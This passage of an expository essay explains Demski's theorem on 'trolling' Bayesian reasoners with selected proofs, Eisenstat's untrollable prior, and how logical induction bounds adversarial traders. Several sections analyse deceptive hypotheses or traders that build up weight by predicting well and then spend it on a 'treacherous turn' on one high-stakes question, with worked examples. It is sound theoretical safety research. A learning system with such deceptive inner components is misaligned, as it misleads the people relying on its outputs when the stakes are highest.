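The proof rules out one of the two cases in which A is true and neither of the cases in which A is false, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. Demski's real-life example is a theorem called the Banach–Tarski paradox. It shows that if the axiom of choice holds, one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. People who learn this sometimes become less confident in the axiom.

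To raise A's probability again, the troll picks a new sentence C that is independent of A and has probability 1/2. The two cases where A is true then have probability 1/6 each, and the two where A is false have probability 1/3 each. A proof that C implies A rules out the case where C is true and A is false. The remaining cases have a total probability of 2/3, and those where A is true make up 1/3, so the probability of A returns to 1/2.

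The troll can repeat the cycle with new sentences or keep moving the probability of A in one direction. The odds of A are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A proof that A implies B multiplies these odds by the probability of B given A, which is one half here, and a proof that C implies A doubles them. Ten proofs of the first kind reduce the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/1025. Twenty of the second kind then raise it to 1024/1025.

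In Demski's construction, B is a theorem that the reasoner has not yet recognised, and "A implies B" is provable because B is. If the troll had shown the reasoner B itself, the probability of A would have stayed at 1/2, because A and B are independent. The manipulation works because the troll reveals only a weaker consequence of B. Learning B later would undo that step, but the troll can move on to other sentences before then.

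### Why the troll never runs out of proofs

Demski gives two versions of the theorem. The simpler one, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, concerns sentences of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It makes four assumptions:

- A program can compute the reasoner's probabilities.
- The probabilities obey the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem has a probability of zero.
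- When the reasoner sees a proof, it updates on the theorem by Bayes' rule.

Given these assumptions, the troll can push the probability of any sentence as high or as low as it likes, provided that probability starts strictly between 0 and 1.

To halve the odds of A, the troll needs a theorem B whose probability given A is at most one half. Such a theorem always exists, because no program can output yes or no for every sentence, with yes for all provable sentences and no for all refutable ones. If the reasoner's probabilities given A were above one half for every theorem and at most one half for every refutable sentence, computing them would give such a program. So, given A, either some theorem has probability at most one half, and the troll can use it as B, or some refutable sentence has probability above one half, and the troll can use its negation, which is a theorem with probability below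 one half. The same argument with "not A" in place of A gives a suitable C.

The reasoner's updated beliefs still meet all four conditions, so the argument applies again after every proof.

In the other version, the reasoner updates on the fact that a theorem is provable instead of on the theorem itself. This somewhat limits which sentences' probabilities the troll can move, but the conclusion is much the same. Demski also shows that the troll does not need to control the whole supply of proofs. It can insert extra theorems into any given sequence so that the probability of some sentence, one the axioms neither prove nor refute, never settles.

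Demski argues that the troll can also manipulate a reasoner's beliefs about sentences that someone will eventually prove or refute, so the problem matters even if one doesn't care about questions that will never have an answer. The probabilities of these sentences end up at 1 or 0 once the proof or refutation arrives, but they can be wildly wrong until then, and people may act on a high-stakes question before it is settled.

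### Predicting the troll

Someone at MIRI suggested that the reasoner should consider the source of its information. A person who sees balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions about the colours in the pit depending on whether someone picked the balls at random or by some policy. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes a salesman who must tell the truth about a box that may contain a diamond but can choose which truths to tell. If a reasoner fully expects the troll to prove that A implies B, seeing the proof should hardly change the reasoner's beliefs.

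Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, argues that this defence fails against a simple troll. The troll goes through all the theorems of arithmetic and, for each theorem *y*, proves to the reasoner that A implies *y*. Each proof multiplies the odds of A by the probability the reasoner gave to seeing that proof if A were true. With good predictions these factors approach 1, but their product can still shrink to zero. For example, the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on approach 1, but the first 999 multiply to 1/1,000.

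The troll would fail only if the product stayed above zero. The prior would then assign positive probability to A and all the theorems of arithmetic together. Sampling from it would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which is impossible for a computable prior. The troll therefore succeeds even if its method is easy to predict and the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll.

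A reasoner that proves theorems faster than the troll learns nothing from the troll's proofs, provided the troll does not influence the order in which the reasoner looks for proofs. Demski accepts this, but it does little to ease his main worry, which is that a reasoner's own theorem prover might produce proofs in a misleading order. He treats the troll as a personification of that risk.

A more drastic remedy is to give up Bayesian updating on proofs. Demski had wanted reasoners to update this way because any other way of revising beliefs seemed likely to make them disagree with their future selves and want to rewrite themselves. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he concluded that this requirement was too strong. The calculations that determine how a reasoner will respond to each proof may be too complicated for it to predict, but it can still trust its future beliefs when choosing plans.

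### Eisenstat's untrollable mathematician

Sam Eisenstat, a MIRI researcher, found a way to keep Bayesian updating. Demski presented it in 2018 in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The construction gives each sentence S a fixed, positive probability μ(S) of being drawn, and these probabilities add up to 1. A random process draws sentences one after another and discards any that contradict the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears in the resulting sequence.

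Demski had already proposed a prior of this kind. Eisenstat's new idea was to interpret the sequence as the order in which proofs arrive. When S arrives as the tenth theorem, the reasoner updates on the fact that S is the tenth sentence in the sequence. Demski's theorem assumes that the reasoner updates only on S or on S being provable, so it does not apply to a reasoner that also learns S's position.

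As long as the theorems so far have not settled A, the next draw could be A, with a probability of at least μ(A), or its negation, with a probability of at least μ(not A). The probability of A therefore always satisfies:

μ(A) ≤ *P*(A) ≤ 1 − μ(not A)

If each draw has a probability of 1 per cent, no order of proofs can push the probability of A below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent. In the earlier cycle, seven proofs would have been enough to push it below 1 per cent.

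The reasoner's beliefs also converge. Suppose μ(A) is 1 per cent and the proofs never settle A. Choose a finite set of sentences such that the chance of drawing one outside it is only 0.01 per cent. The process then has at least about a 99 per cent chance of settling A before it draws any outside sentence. A finite set has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so eventually new theorems stop ruling any out. After that, theorems can affect A only when the process draws an outside sentence before settling A, which happens at most about 1 per cent of the time. A larger set makes the remaining effect as small as one likes.

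The final probabilities depend only on which theorems arrive, not on their order. If every theorem of Peano arithmetic eventually arrives, these probabilities are consistent with the axioms.

But the protection is uneven. A commenter under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn explanation of the result, pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a μ above any given positive level. At most 100 can have a μ of 1 per cent or more. If A and its negation each have a μ of one in a million, a troll may still be able to move A's probability between 0.0001 and 99.9999 per cent before it settles. The commenter found this especially unnatural for infinite families of sentences that seem essentially alike, since only finitely many members of each family get useful protection.

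Eisenstat's reasoner also learns very little about the source of the proofs it sees. It expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution, no matter how many one-sided proofs a troll has shown it. Another commenter called this "a bit cheaty". The reasoner checks only for contradictions that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" can reveal, so at any finite time it may give some probability to combinations of sentences that a longer proof would rule out. Demski still considered logical induction the best available theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction also resists trolls, though its updates are not exactly Bayesian.

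### Outside and inside adversaries

A troll is an adversary outside the learner. It influences the learner's beliefs only by selecting the evidence that the learner updates on. An adversarial hypothesis is inside the learner and gets its influence from its weight in the mixture. Each can occur without the other. Nobody selected the observations in the earlier example of round 1,001, so the adversarial hypothesis there needed no troll. Demski's theorem shows that a troll can succeed even if no part of the prior has an aim.

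A learner defended against trolls can therefore still be vulnerable to adversarial hypotheses. Rearranging the first 1,000 observations in that example would not change the weights or the confident wrong answer that follows. Bounds like Eisenstat's would not help much either, since a range of 1 to 99 per cent still allows 99 per cent confidence in a falsehood.

A defence against trolls would be more useful in a learner that consults its hypotheses when deciding what to prove or observe next. An adversarial hypothesis could then act as a troll by steering the learner towards misleading evidence. If the learner's final beliefs do not depend on the order of proofs, the steering cannot have a permanent effect, but it could still mislead the learner on a high-stakes question that comes up early.

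*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018), an attempt to improve Eisenstat's prior, shows how inside adversaries can return. It adds a growing pool of programs that judge which sentences can come next, so that the reasoner can learn patterns in the theorems it sees. When the programs disagree about a sentence, the total weight on each side determines its probability, and the programs on the losing side leave the pool. The post argues that programs that are always right should prevail in the long run, because every wrong one eventually drops out. But it acknowledges that a searcher with enough computing power will find programs that fit the entire history and disagree about the next sentence, and that some patterns may hold for a long time and then stop. Before dropping out, a program of this kind could make the reasoner confident in a false sentence if it outweighed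 the correct programs.

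## How logical induction limits adversarial traders

A logical inductor combines traders instead of hypotheses. A hypothesis in a mixture has to predict every observation, whereas a trader only bets against the inductor's current probabilities and can skip questions where it has nothing to offer. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties people had wanted in a reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics. They designed their algorithm to have two of these: a computer can run it, and no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it. Ten of the others turned out to follow from these two.

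### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

Each day, the inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75 per cent. The inductor must buy or sell any number of shares, including fractions, at the current price.

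Proofs come from a deductive process, which is any computable procedure that adds finitely many sentences to a list each day and never removes one. In the standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

The axioms leave some sentences open forever, so a trader's holdings have to be valued before every sentence is settled. The theory values them in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to each sentence. It is plausible on day *n* if it makes every sentence proved by that day true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds contradict the axioms in ways that only longer proofs will reveal, and they are ruled out as more sentences are proved.

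Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. The axioms settle neither sentence, but they prove that at least one is true. Once that theorem is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even though neither sentence will ever be proved.

### Traders and the continuity condition

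A trader produces a trading strategy for each day. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy contains a formula that turns the prices so far, including that day's, into a number of shares to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³.

One simple trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. If the sentence is five cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares in it and sells 0.05 shares in the double negation. The two always have the same truth value, so the trader makes a small profit whether the sentence is true or false, and it doesn't need to know what the sentence means. A trader can therefore contribute just one small piece of logical knowledge. Garrabrant and colleagues see this as a key difference from mixtures, where every expert has to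 predict the world.

The formulas must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in prices can make only a tiny change in the trade. This condition handles the circular dependence between today's prices and today's trades. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. A trader that did exactly this would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do neither at some price in between. In effect, it can read prices only to a limited precision.

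### Exploitation and the criterion

Write *T*ᵢ for everything a trader buys, sells, pays and receives on day *i*, and *W*(…) for the value of a set of holdings in world *W*. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ *W*(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₙ) : *n* is any day and *W* is any world plausible on day *n* }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market here is a computable sequence of daily prices. Garrabrant and colleagues define their criterion as follows:

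A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.

A logical inductor is any market that satisfies the criterion, which means that no efficient trading strategy can make an unlimited amount of money while risking only a limited amount.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader never risks more than $4.50, the cost of its first nine shares. From then on it gains 50 cents every day without limit, so it exploits the market. A trader whose winnings stopped at a million dollars would not count as exploiting it.

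The logical induction criterion is weaker than the Dutch book condition that supports ordinary probability theory. Anyone who knows a mathematical fact that a reasoner does not can construct a Dutch book against that reasoner, so Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient strategies and only unlimited gains. They prove that for every deductive process, some computable market meets this standard. They do so by giving an algorithm that combines a budgeter, a trading firm and a market maker.

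### The budgeter

The budgeter scales down a trader's bets so that the trader can never lose more than a budget of *b* dollars in any plausible world. Suppose the budget is $10 and the trader is already $6 down in some plausible world, which leaves $4. If today's trade would lose another $8 in that world, the budgeter halves the whole trade. Because the original trade would have exceeded the budget, the budgeter also cancels all later trades.

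The budgeter does not change the trades of a trader that would never exceed its budget. An exploiting trader has bounded losses by definition, so some whole number of dollars is larger than those losses. With that budget, the trader makes the same trades as before.

### The trading firm

The trading firm combines all efficient traders into one. This requires a list of them, but no general method can determine whether a program always runs in polynomial time. The construction therefore lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, so that every efficient trader is included. Each program runs for at most the number of steps its polynomial allows, and is treated as making no trade if it has not produced a valid strategy by then.

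Trader *k* joins the firm on day *k*. The firm includes one version of it for each budget of *b* = 1, 2, 3, … dollars and multiplies that version's trades by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights add up to 1. There are infinitely many budgets, but the firm's trade takes only a finite computation because all budgets above a certain size leave the trader's orders unchanged.

The version with budget *b* can lose at most *b* dollars, so it can cost the firm at most *b* · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars. These bounds add up to $2 over all traders and budgets, so the firm can never lose more than that, even if all its members trade badly or adversarially.

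The budgets also reduce the influence of a trader that keeps losing. When the trader's original trades have left it *L* dollars down in some plausible world, every version with a budget of *L* or less stops trading. The remaining versions have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᴸ, so each further dollar of loss halves the trader's weight. However, a trader that is $50 ahead in every plausible world can lose $50 without any version having to stop, so a trader that has predicted well can use its winnings to cover the losses from a treacherous turn.

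### The market maker

The market maker sets the day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing from its trade. Suppose the firm contains two traders, who disagree about one sentence. At price *p*, the first buys 5 × (0.9 − *p*) shares and the second buys 0.3 − *p* shares, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 4.8 − 6*p* shares, which is zero when the price is 80 cents. The first trader then buys half a share and the second sells half a share. If the sentence is true, the first gains ten cents and the second loses ten. If it is false, the second gains 40 cents and the first loses 40. The firm breaks even either way because its traders have made equal and opposite bets.

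A trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of all the other sentences, so the market maker has to find all the prices together. One rule adjusts each price by adding the number of shares of that sentence the firm would buy, then lowers any result above 1 to 1 and raises any result below 0 to 0. This rule is continuous because the traders' orders change continuously with prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore shows that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

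At these prices, the firm buys a sentence only at $1 and sells one only at $0, since otherwise the rule would have raised or lowered the price further. A share bought for $1 can't gain value, and a share sold for $0 brings in no money, so the firm can't profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem proves that suitable prices exist but doesn't give a way to find them, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n* in every world. Continuity guarantees that such fractions exist close to the fixed point. The algorithm can check each candidate because the firm trades in finitely many sentences each day, so there are only finitely many combinations of true and false to check. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1.

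The market maker does not take proofs as input, so they affect prices only through the budgeter, which stops counting a trader's losses in a world once a proof has ruled that world out. A trader that bought a sentence before it was proved then has more money to bet with.

### Why no trader can exploit the prices

Suppose some efficient trader exploits these prices. It is number *k* on the firm's list, and for some budget *b* the budgeter never interferes with it. With that budget, the trader gains without limit, and the firm receives 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ of those gains. The firm's other members can lose at most $2 in total, so the firm must also gain without limit. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

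The same argument limits how much each trader can win. Let *X* be the gain, in some plausible world, of trader *k* with budget *b*. The firm's gain is at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · *X* − 2 and less than 1. Therefore:

*X* < 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ

A trader with weight *w* can win less than 3/*w* dollars, however long it trades. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from two of their lemmas. For trader number 10 with a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144, and for number 100 with the same budget it is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. The bound is much looser than the one for mixtures, where a hypothesis with weight *w* can beat the mixture by at most log(1/*w*) bits.

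### Learning patterns ahead of proof

Logical inductors can learn to price theorems near $1 before proofs of them are found. Suppose an efficient program writes down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, whose proofs may grow longer at any rate. The price of φₙ on day *n* then approaches $1 as *n* grows, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction. An inductor that raised prices only when proofs arrived could also eventually price every theorem at $1, but on day *n* it might not yet have a proof of φₙ.

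Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program until it finishes proves the claim for any single input. The inductor's price for "the output on input *n* is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 by day *n*, perhaps centuries before the program would finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who begins to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved claims after checking enough earlier ones.

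The argument uses a trader that buys a share in φₙ when its price is below 95 cents, waits until φₙ is proved, then looks for another share priced below 95 cents. It makes at least five cents each time and never risks more than its initial dollar. If prices below 95 cents kept occurring forever, this trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

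Similar traders enforce relationships between sentences. If exactly one of three sentences is true and their prices add up to $1.20, a trader can collect $1.20 by selling one share of each and will owe only $1. If an efficient program can generate an endless sequence of triples that each contain exactly one true sentence, the sum of the *n*th triple's prices on day *n* therefore approaches $1, even if nobody can yet tell which sentence is true.

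The inductor also learns frequencies when it can't learn individual answers. For example, each sentence in a series might claim that a particular, extremely distant digit of π is 7. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a group of these sentences of which more or fewer than a tenth are true, the price of each new sentence approaches ten cents. If prices repeatedly fell to five cents, a trader could buy shares then and make an average profit of five cents on each.

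All these results are robustness guarantees in Demski's "for all" sense. They don't assume that the other traders are honest, competent or independent of one another. If an adversarial trader pushes a price away from the pattern, any trader that knows the pattern can profit.

### Calibration and bias

A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, about 80 per cent of the events to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent happen. The calibration theorem for logical inductors applies to an efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle. Suppose the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* is between 79 and 81 cents infinitely often. If the proportion of true sentences among these cases converges, its limit is between 79 and 81 per cent.

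The condition about settling down is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine sentences arranged in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 per cent. But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, and if they are all true, the reasoner's probabilities will look far too low until a larger cluster turns out false.

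Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80 per cent predictions come true too rarely can improve its record by giving 80 per cent to a few things it is sure about. A more demanding test is whether anyone can find a group of questions on which the forecaster is predictably too high or too low. An efficient program selects the group by giving the *i*th sentence a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. The program may use the market's own prices, so it could, for example, select all the days on which the price is above 50 cents.

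The average bias on the selected sentences up to day *n* is:

[*w*₁(*P*₁ − *t*₁) + … + *w*ₙ(*P*ₙ − *t*ₙ)] / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the price of the *i*th sentence on day *i*, and *t*ᵢ is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, it converges to zero.

The result is stronger when the inductor gets good feedback, meaning that an efficient program can work out the answer to each selected question before the inductor has to price the next one. The average bias then always converges to zero, even for clusters and other badly behaved sequences.

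Logical induction addresses one weakness of the total-loss bound for mixtures, which is that the bound counts high-stakes questions the same as any others. If an efficient program can recognise the high-stakes questions and the feedback is good enough, the average bias on those questions alone converges to zero, so an adversarial trader cannot keep the prices of those questions too high or too low on average. The program does not need to know the answers in advance.

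Selective evidence cannot preserve a bias of this kind either. The theorems hold for every deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the axioms, regardless of the order in which proofs arrive. This includes a computable troll that checks the prices before choosing each proof. The troll also cannot keep a price swinging forever, because a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying one share when the price was low and selling it when the price was high. Every price in a logical inductor therefore converges.

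### A sequence that is only partly predictable

Garrabrant uses a sequence of bits to explain what the traders achieve that a mixture does not. The market can handle bits as well as mathematics, since one of its sentences can be "the next bit from the camera is 1", and the deductive process can report the bit when it arrives. In his example, every even-numbered bit is 1, and no computer program can predict the odd-numbered bits. He then adds a hypothesis that somehow predicts every odd bit correctly. This gives it more weight in the mixture, and its false predictions about the even bits then mislead the mixture.

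Suppose the mixture has two hypotheses with equal starting weights. The plain hypothesis gives every even bit a 100 per cent chance of being 1 and every odd bit a 50 per cent chance. The deceiver predicts every odd bit with certainty and usually agrees with the plain hypothesis about even bits. But after every four odd bits, it gives the next even bit only a 10 per cent chance of being 1.

The deceiver's log loss is one bit lower than the plain hypothesis's on each odd round, so it gains four bits between betrayals. It loses log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, at each betrayal, which leaves it with a net gain of about 0.7 bits each time.

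| Betrayal | Deceiver's weight relative to the plain hypothesis beforehand | Mixture's probability for the true bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 to 1 | 15.3% |
| 2nd | 25.6 to 1 | 13.4% |
| 3rd | 41 to 1 | 12.1% |
| 10th | 1,100 to 1 | 10.1% |

The mixture never learns that the even bits are all 1, although one of its two hypotheses, the plain one, predicts every even bit correctly. The plain hypothesis loses weight on the odd bits, which it also has to predict. The log-loss bound still holds, since over the whole sequence the mixture does better than the plain hypothesis and almost as well as the deceiver.

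In a market, a specialist can bet on even bits and leave odd bits alone. It loses nothing on the odd bits, so it still has money to bet when the deceiver begins to deceive. To push the price of "the next even bit is 1" down to ten cents, the deceiver has to sell shares that will turn out to be worth $1, and the specialist buys them.

Suppose the deceiver's order is 9 × (0.1 − *p*) shares and the specialist's is 1 − *p* shares. The orders balance at a price of 19 cents. The specialist buys 0.81 shares and makes about 66 cents, all of it at the deceiver's expense. With these winnings it can place larger orders. If the deceiver's order stays the same, the price rises to 55 cents when the specialist's order is nine times its original size, and to 91 cents when it is 81 times its original size.

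In the mixture, the deceiver replaces its losses with profits from the odd bits. Under logical induction, a trader profits only when prices are wrong, so the deceiver has less to win as its own trades bring the odd-bit prices closer to the truth. Its total winnings across all questions must also stay below 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ for each of its budgets.

One critic replied to Garrabrant that his complaint applied to Bayesian updating in general. For any prior, one can construct a sequence with a simple pattern on the even bits and add a hypothesis that predicts the odd bits correctly but treats the even ones as random. That hypothesis is not adversarial, yet the mixture still fails to learn the pattern. Garrabrant agreed, but said the complaint applies only when the prior gives the actual sequence a probability of zero. If the mixture also contained a hypothesis that predicted the odd bits correctly and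 always predicted 1 on the even bits, that hypothesis would gain 3.3 bits on the deceptive one each time the latter predicted wrongly, and would soon outweigh it.

The example therefore concerns learning without realizability. It does not show that Solomonoff's own mixture has this fault, because his hypotheses are all computable and the deceiver is not. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff induction learns computable patterns on part of a sequence, even if the rest is unpredictable. Garrabrant's point was that any such success depends on which hypotheses the mixture contains. The market will still learn the predictable parts if uncomputable traders are added, because its success comes from how it combines its traders.

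This matters for mathematics because no efficient program can predict all mathematical truths. A mixture of efficient programs therefore contains no hypothesis that is good everywhere, so a log-loss bound that compares the mixture with its best hypothesis isn't useful. To learn a particular pattern, a market needs only a trader that is good at that pattern.

### How often an adversarial trader can succeed

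An adversarial trader cannot keep distorting a logical inductor's prices in a recognisable pattern forever. The simplest case is an efficiently generated sequence of sentences that the deductive process will eventually prove. A trader that has won money by predicting other sentences well may spend it to push some of the prices in this sequence below 90 cents, but by provability induction it can do this only finitely many times.

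The bound on winnings gives a rough idea of how many betrayals can occur. Suppose a corrective trader holds at most one share at a time, buying when a price in the sequence falls below 90 cents and buying again only after a proof has settled the previous bet. It makes at least ten cents per bet and needs a budget of only $1. Leaving aside the small adjustments that continuity requires, it can win fewer than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺¹ / 0.1 bets, where *k* is its number on the firm's list. For *k* = 10, that is fewer than 61,440 bets. This count excludes betrayals that occur while the trader is waiting for a proof, but the theorem ensures that their number is finite too.

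The corrective trader only has to recognise the kind of sentence on which prices are too low, without identifying the adversary or predicting the next betrayal. If the sentences in the sequence are not all true, logical induction instead guarantees that the average bias on them converges to zero, provided that feedback on each selected question arrives before the next one.

The limit of 61,440 bets depends only on the corrective trader's place in the list and the size of the error. Adding more adversarial traders, or having them cooperate more closely, doesn't change it.

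## Why logical induction does not solve benign induction

A limit of 61,440 bets is reassuring when each error does little harm, but it gives no protection on a high-stakes question that comes up only once, because the first betrayal falls well within the limit. Garrabrant gave no reasons when he commented that logical induction does not solve benign induction, but the theory provides at least six. Garrabrant and colleagues state some outright, and others follow from their definitions.

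### One betrayal, paid for out of earlier winnings

A simplified market makes the problem easy to calculate. Each trader has some money and assigns a probability to "yes" on every question. It bets all its money each time, putting a fraction equal to that probability on "yes" and the rest on "no". The price of "yes" is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If the answer is "yes", each trader's wealth is multiplied by its probability divided by the price.

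An adversarial trader and an honest trader start with $5 each. The adversary predicts the answers to the first two questions much better than the honest trader does. The third question is high-stakes.

| Question | Adversary's wealth beforehand | Honest trader's wealth beforehand | Adversary's belief in the true answer | Honest trader's belief in the true answer | Price of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
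| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 |
| 2 | $7.50 | $2.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.750 |
| 3 (high-stakes) | $9.00 | $1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.108 |
| 4 | $0.83 | $9.17 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.908 |

On question 3, the price of the true answer is (9 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99) / 10, or 0.108. The adversary then loses $8.17, including everything it won earlier, and the honest trader gains the same amount. When the same disagreement arises on question 4, the price of the true answer is 0.908. The market has recovered after a single error, but anyone who had to act on question 3 acted at a price of 0.108. The adversary can also recover, because five more questions like the first two would give it about 96 per cent of the money again.

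This market is a Bayesian mixture with wealth in place of weight, so it has the same log-loss bound and the same weakness. But in the full algorithm, traders can skip questions, and prices balance their orders instead of averaging their beliefs, which makes it harder for an adversary to get rich.

But an adversary that is already rich can still pay for a betrayal. The budgeter lets a trader lose its budget plus whatever it has already won. Suppose trader number *k* has winnings of *X* dollars that no longer depend on any open question. The version with budget *b* can lose *b* + *X* dollars and has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Adding up all the versions, the most the trader can put at risk through the firm is:

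(2 + *X*) · 2⁻ᵏ dollars

If the honest trader is number 10 and has won nothing, it can risk 2/1,024 of a dollar. If the adversary is number 11 and has won $34, it can risk 36/2,048 of a dollar, nine times as much. Suppose the honest trader spends all it can buying a true sentence that has not yet been proved, and the adversary risks all it can selling it. At price *p*, a buyer risks *p* per share and a seller risks 1 − *p*, so the two orders balance at ten cents. Garrabrant and colleagues do not work out this example, but it follows from their formulas if the firm's other traders do not trade that sentence.

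The adversary can stop trading and keep its money until a suitable question comes up, because winnings never expire. It had to earn its $34 by correcting wrong prices, and opportunities to do so become rarer as prices improve. This limits the adversary, but the general bound on winnings still allows trader number 11 to win up to $12,288 with a budget of $1. A rule that made unused winnings expire would also hurt honest specialists, who may have to wait a long time for a question they understand.

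### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, and one of them is a logical inductor, then so is the other. They call this theorem closure under finite perturbations.

In their example, someone sets every price in a logical inductor to zero on the 23rd day. On that day, the market gives both "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation a probability of zero. It is still a logical inductor, roughly because a trader can gain only a finite amount on finitely many days, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains.

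The theorem applies equally to the first million days, or to any finite set of days that an adversary might choose. Proving that a system satisfies the criterion therefore gives no information about its prices on any particular day. The results on calibration, bias and provability have the same limitation, since they all describe the limit as the number of days goes to infinity. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that a logical inductor may occasionally jump to unwarranted conclusions and add that it always corrects these errors, but on a high-stakes question the correction comes too late.

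The theorem is about the criterion, but the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct does more than the criterion requires. On day 23, its market maker sets prices at which the firm can gain no more than about a hundred-thousandth of a cent in any world. This limits the combined gain of the firm's traders but does not make any one price accurate. The firm also has only 23 traders that day, so if trader 24 is the first that has the right answer to a question, it cannot affect that day's price.

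Users might hope to wait until the prices are reliable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general method can tell them how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin of error, such as one cent, and output a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. Such a program would make it possible to decide whether any given sentence is provable, by running two searches at once:

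1. The first search looks for a proof of the sentence.
2. The second search looks for a margin, and a day later than the program's output for that margin, on which the price is further from $1 than the margin allows.

If the sentence is provable, the first search eventually succeeds and the second never does. If it is not provable, its price converges to a value below $1, so the second search succeeds. One of the two searches always finishes with the right answer, so together they would decide provability. No program can do this for a theory as rich as arithmetic, so the waiting-time program cannot exist.

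The result covers all provable sentences together, so narrower classes may still have computable waiting times. For example, if users know that a sentence will be proved or refuted within a year, they can wait a year. But then they are relying on the proof and get no benefit from the inductor's ability to predict before a proof arrives.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave open the tradeoff between a logical inductor's running time and how fast its prices converge. They do not specify their algorithm's running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They describe logical induction as having "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", and compare it with Solomonoff's theory, which is also an ideal not meant to be run.

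### Bets count money, not harm

In the simplified market, the adversary spent $8.17 to push the price of the true answer down to 0.108. That cost and the honest trader's reward for betting correctly would both be the same whether the question was about tomorrow's rain or the safety of a reactor. Nothing in the market therefore attracts more money to bets on the true answer when more depends on it.

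The criterion rules out traders that win without limit but places no restriction on traders that lose, because the definition of exploitation measures a trader's success only by the value of its holdings. A trader can throw away all its money on a day chosen for reasons unrelated to profit, and the market is still a logical inductor. If a trader's program simulates agents who care about what people do with the price, those agents may consider the loss worthwhile if it influences a decision.

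In an ordinary prediction market, manipulation is partly self-correcting. When a manipulator sells shares too cheaply, other people can profit by buying them, and anyone who knows better can bring in outside money. Traders in a logical inductor can't bring in outside money. By the formula above, trader number k can risk at most 2 · 2⁻ᵏ dollars through the firm until it has won something. For trader number 100, this is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ dollars, however certain the trader is and however large the error in the price.

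Increasing the payout on important questions would not help with the first betrayal either. If each share paid $100 instead of $1, both sides could afford only a hundredth as many shares, and the price that balances their orders would be the same fraction of the payout as before.

The result on bias gives some protection if high-stakes questions are recognisable and their answers arrive in time. A logical inductor is therefore more useful to someone who faces thousands of comparable high-stakes questions than to someone who faces one. Even over thousands of questions, the average bias can be close to zero while the error on a single question is disastrous.

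### Questions with late answers or none

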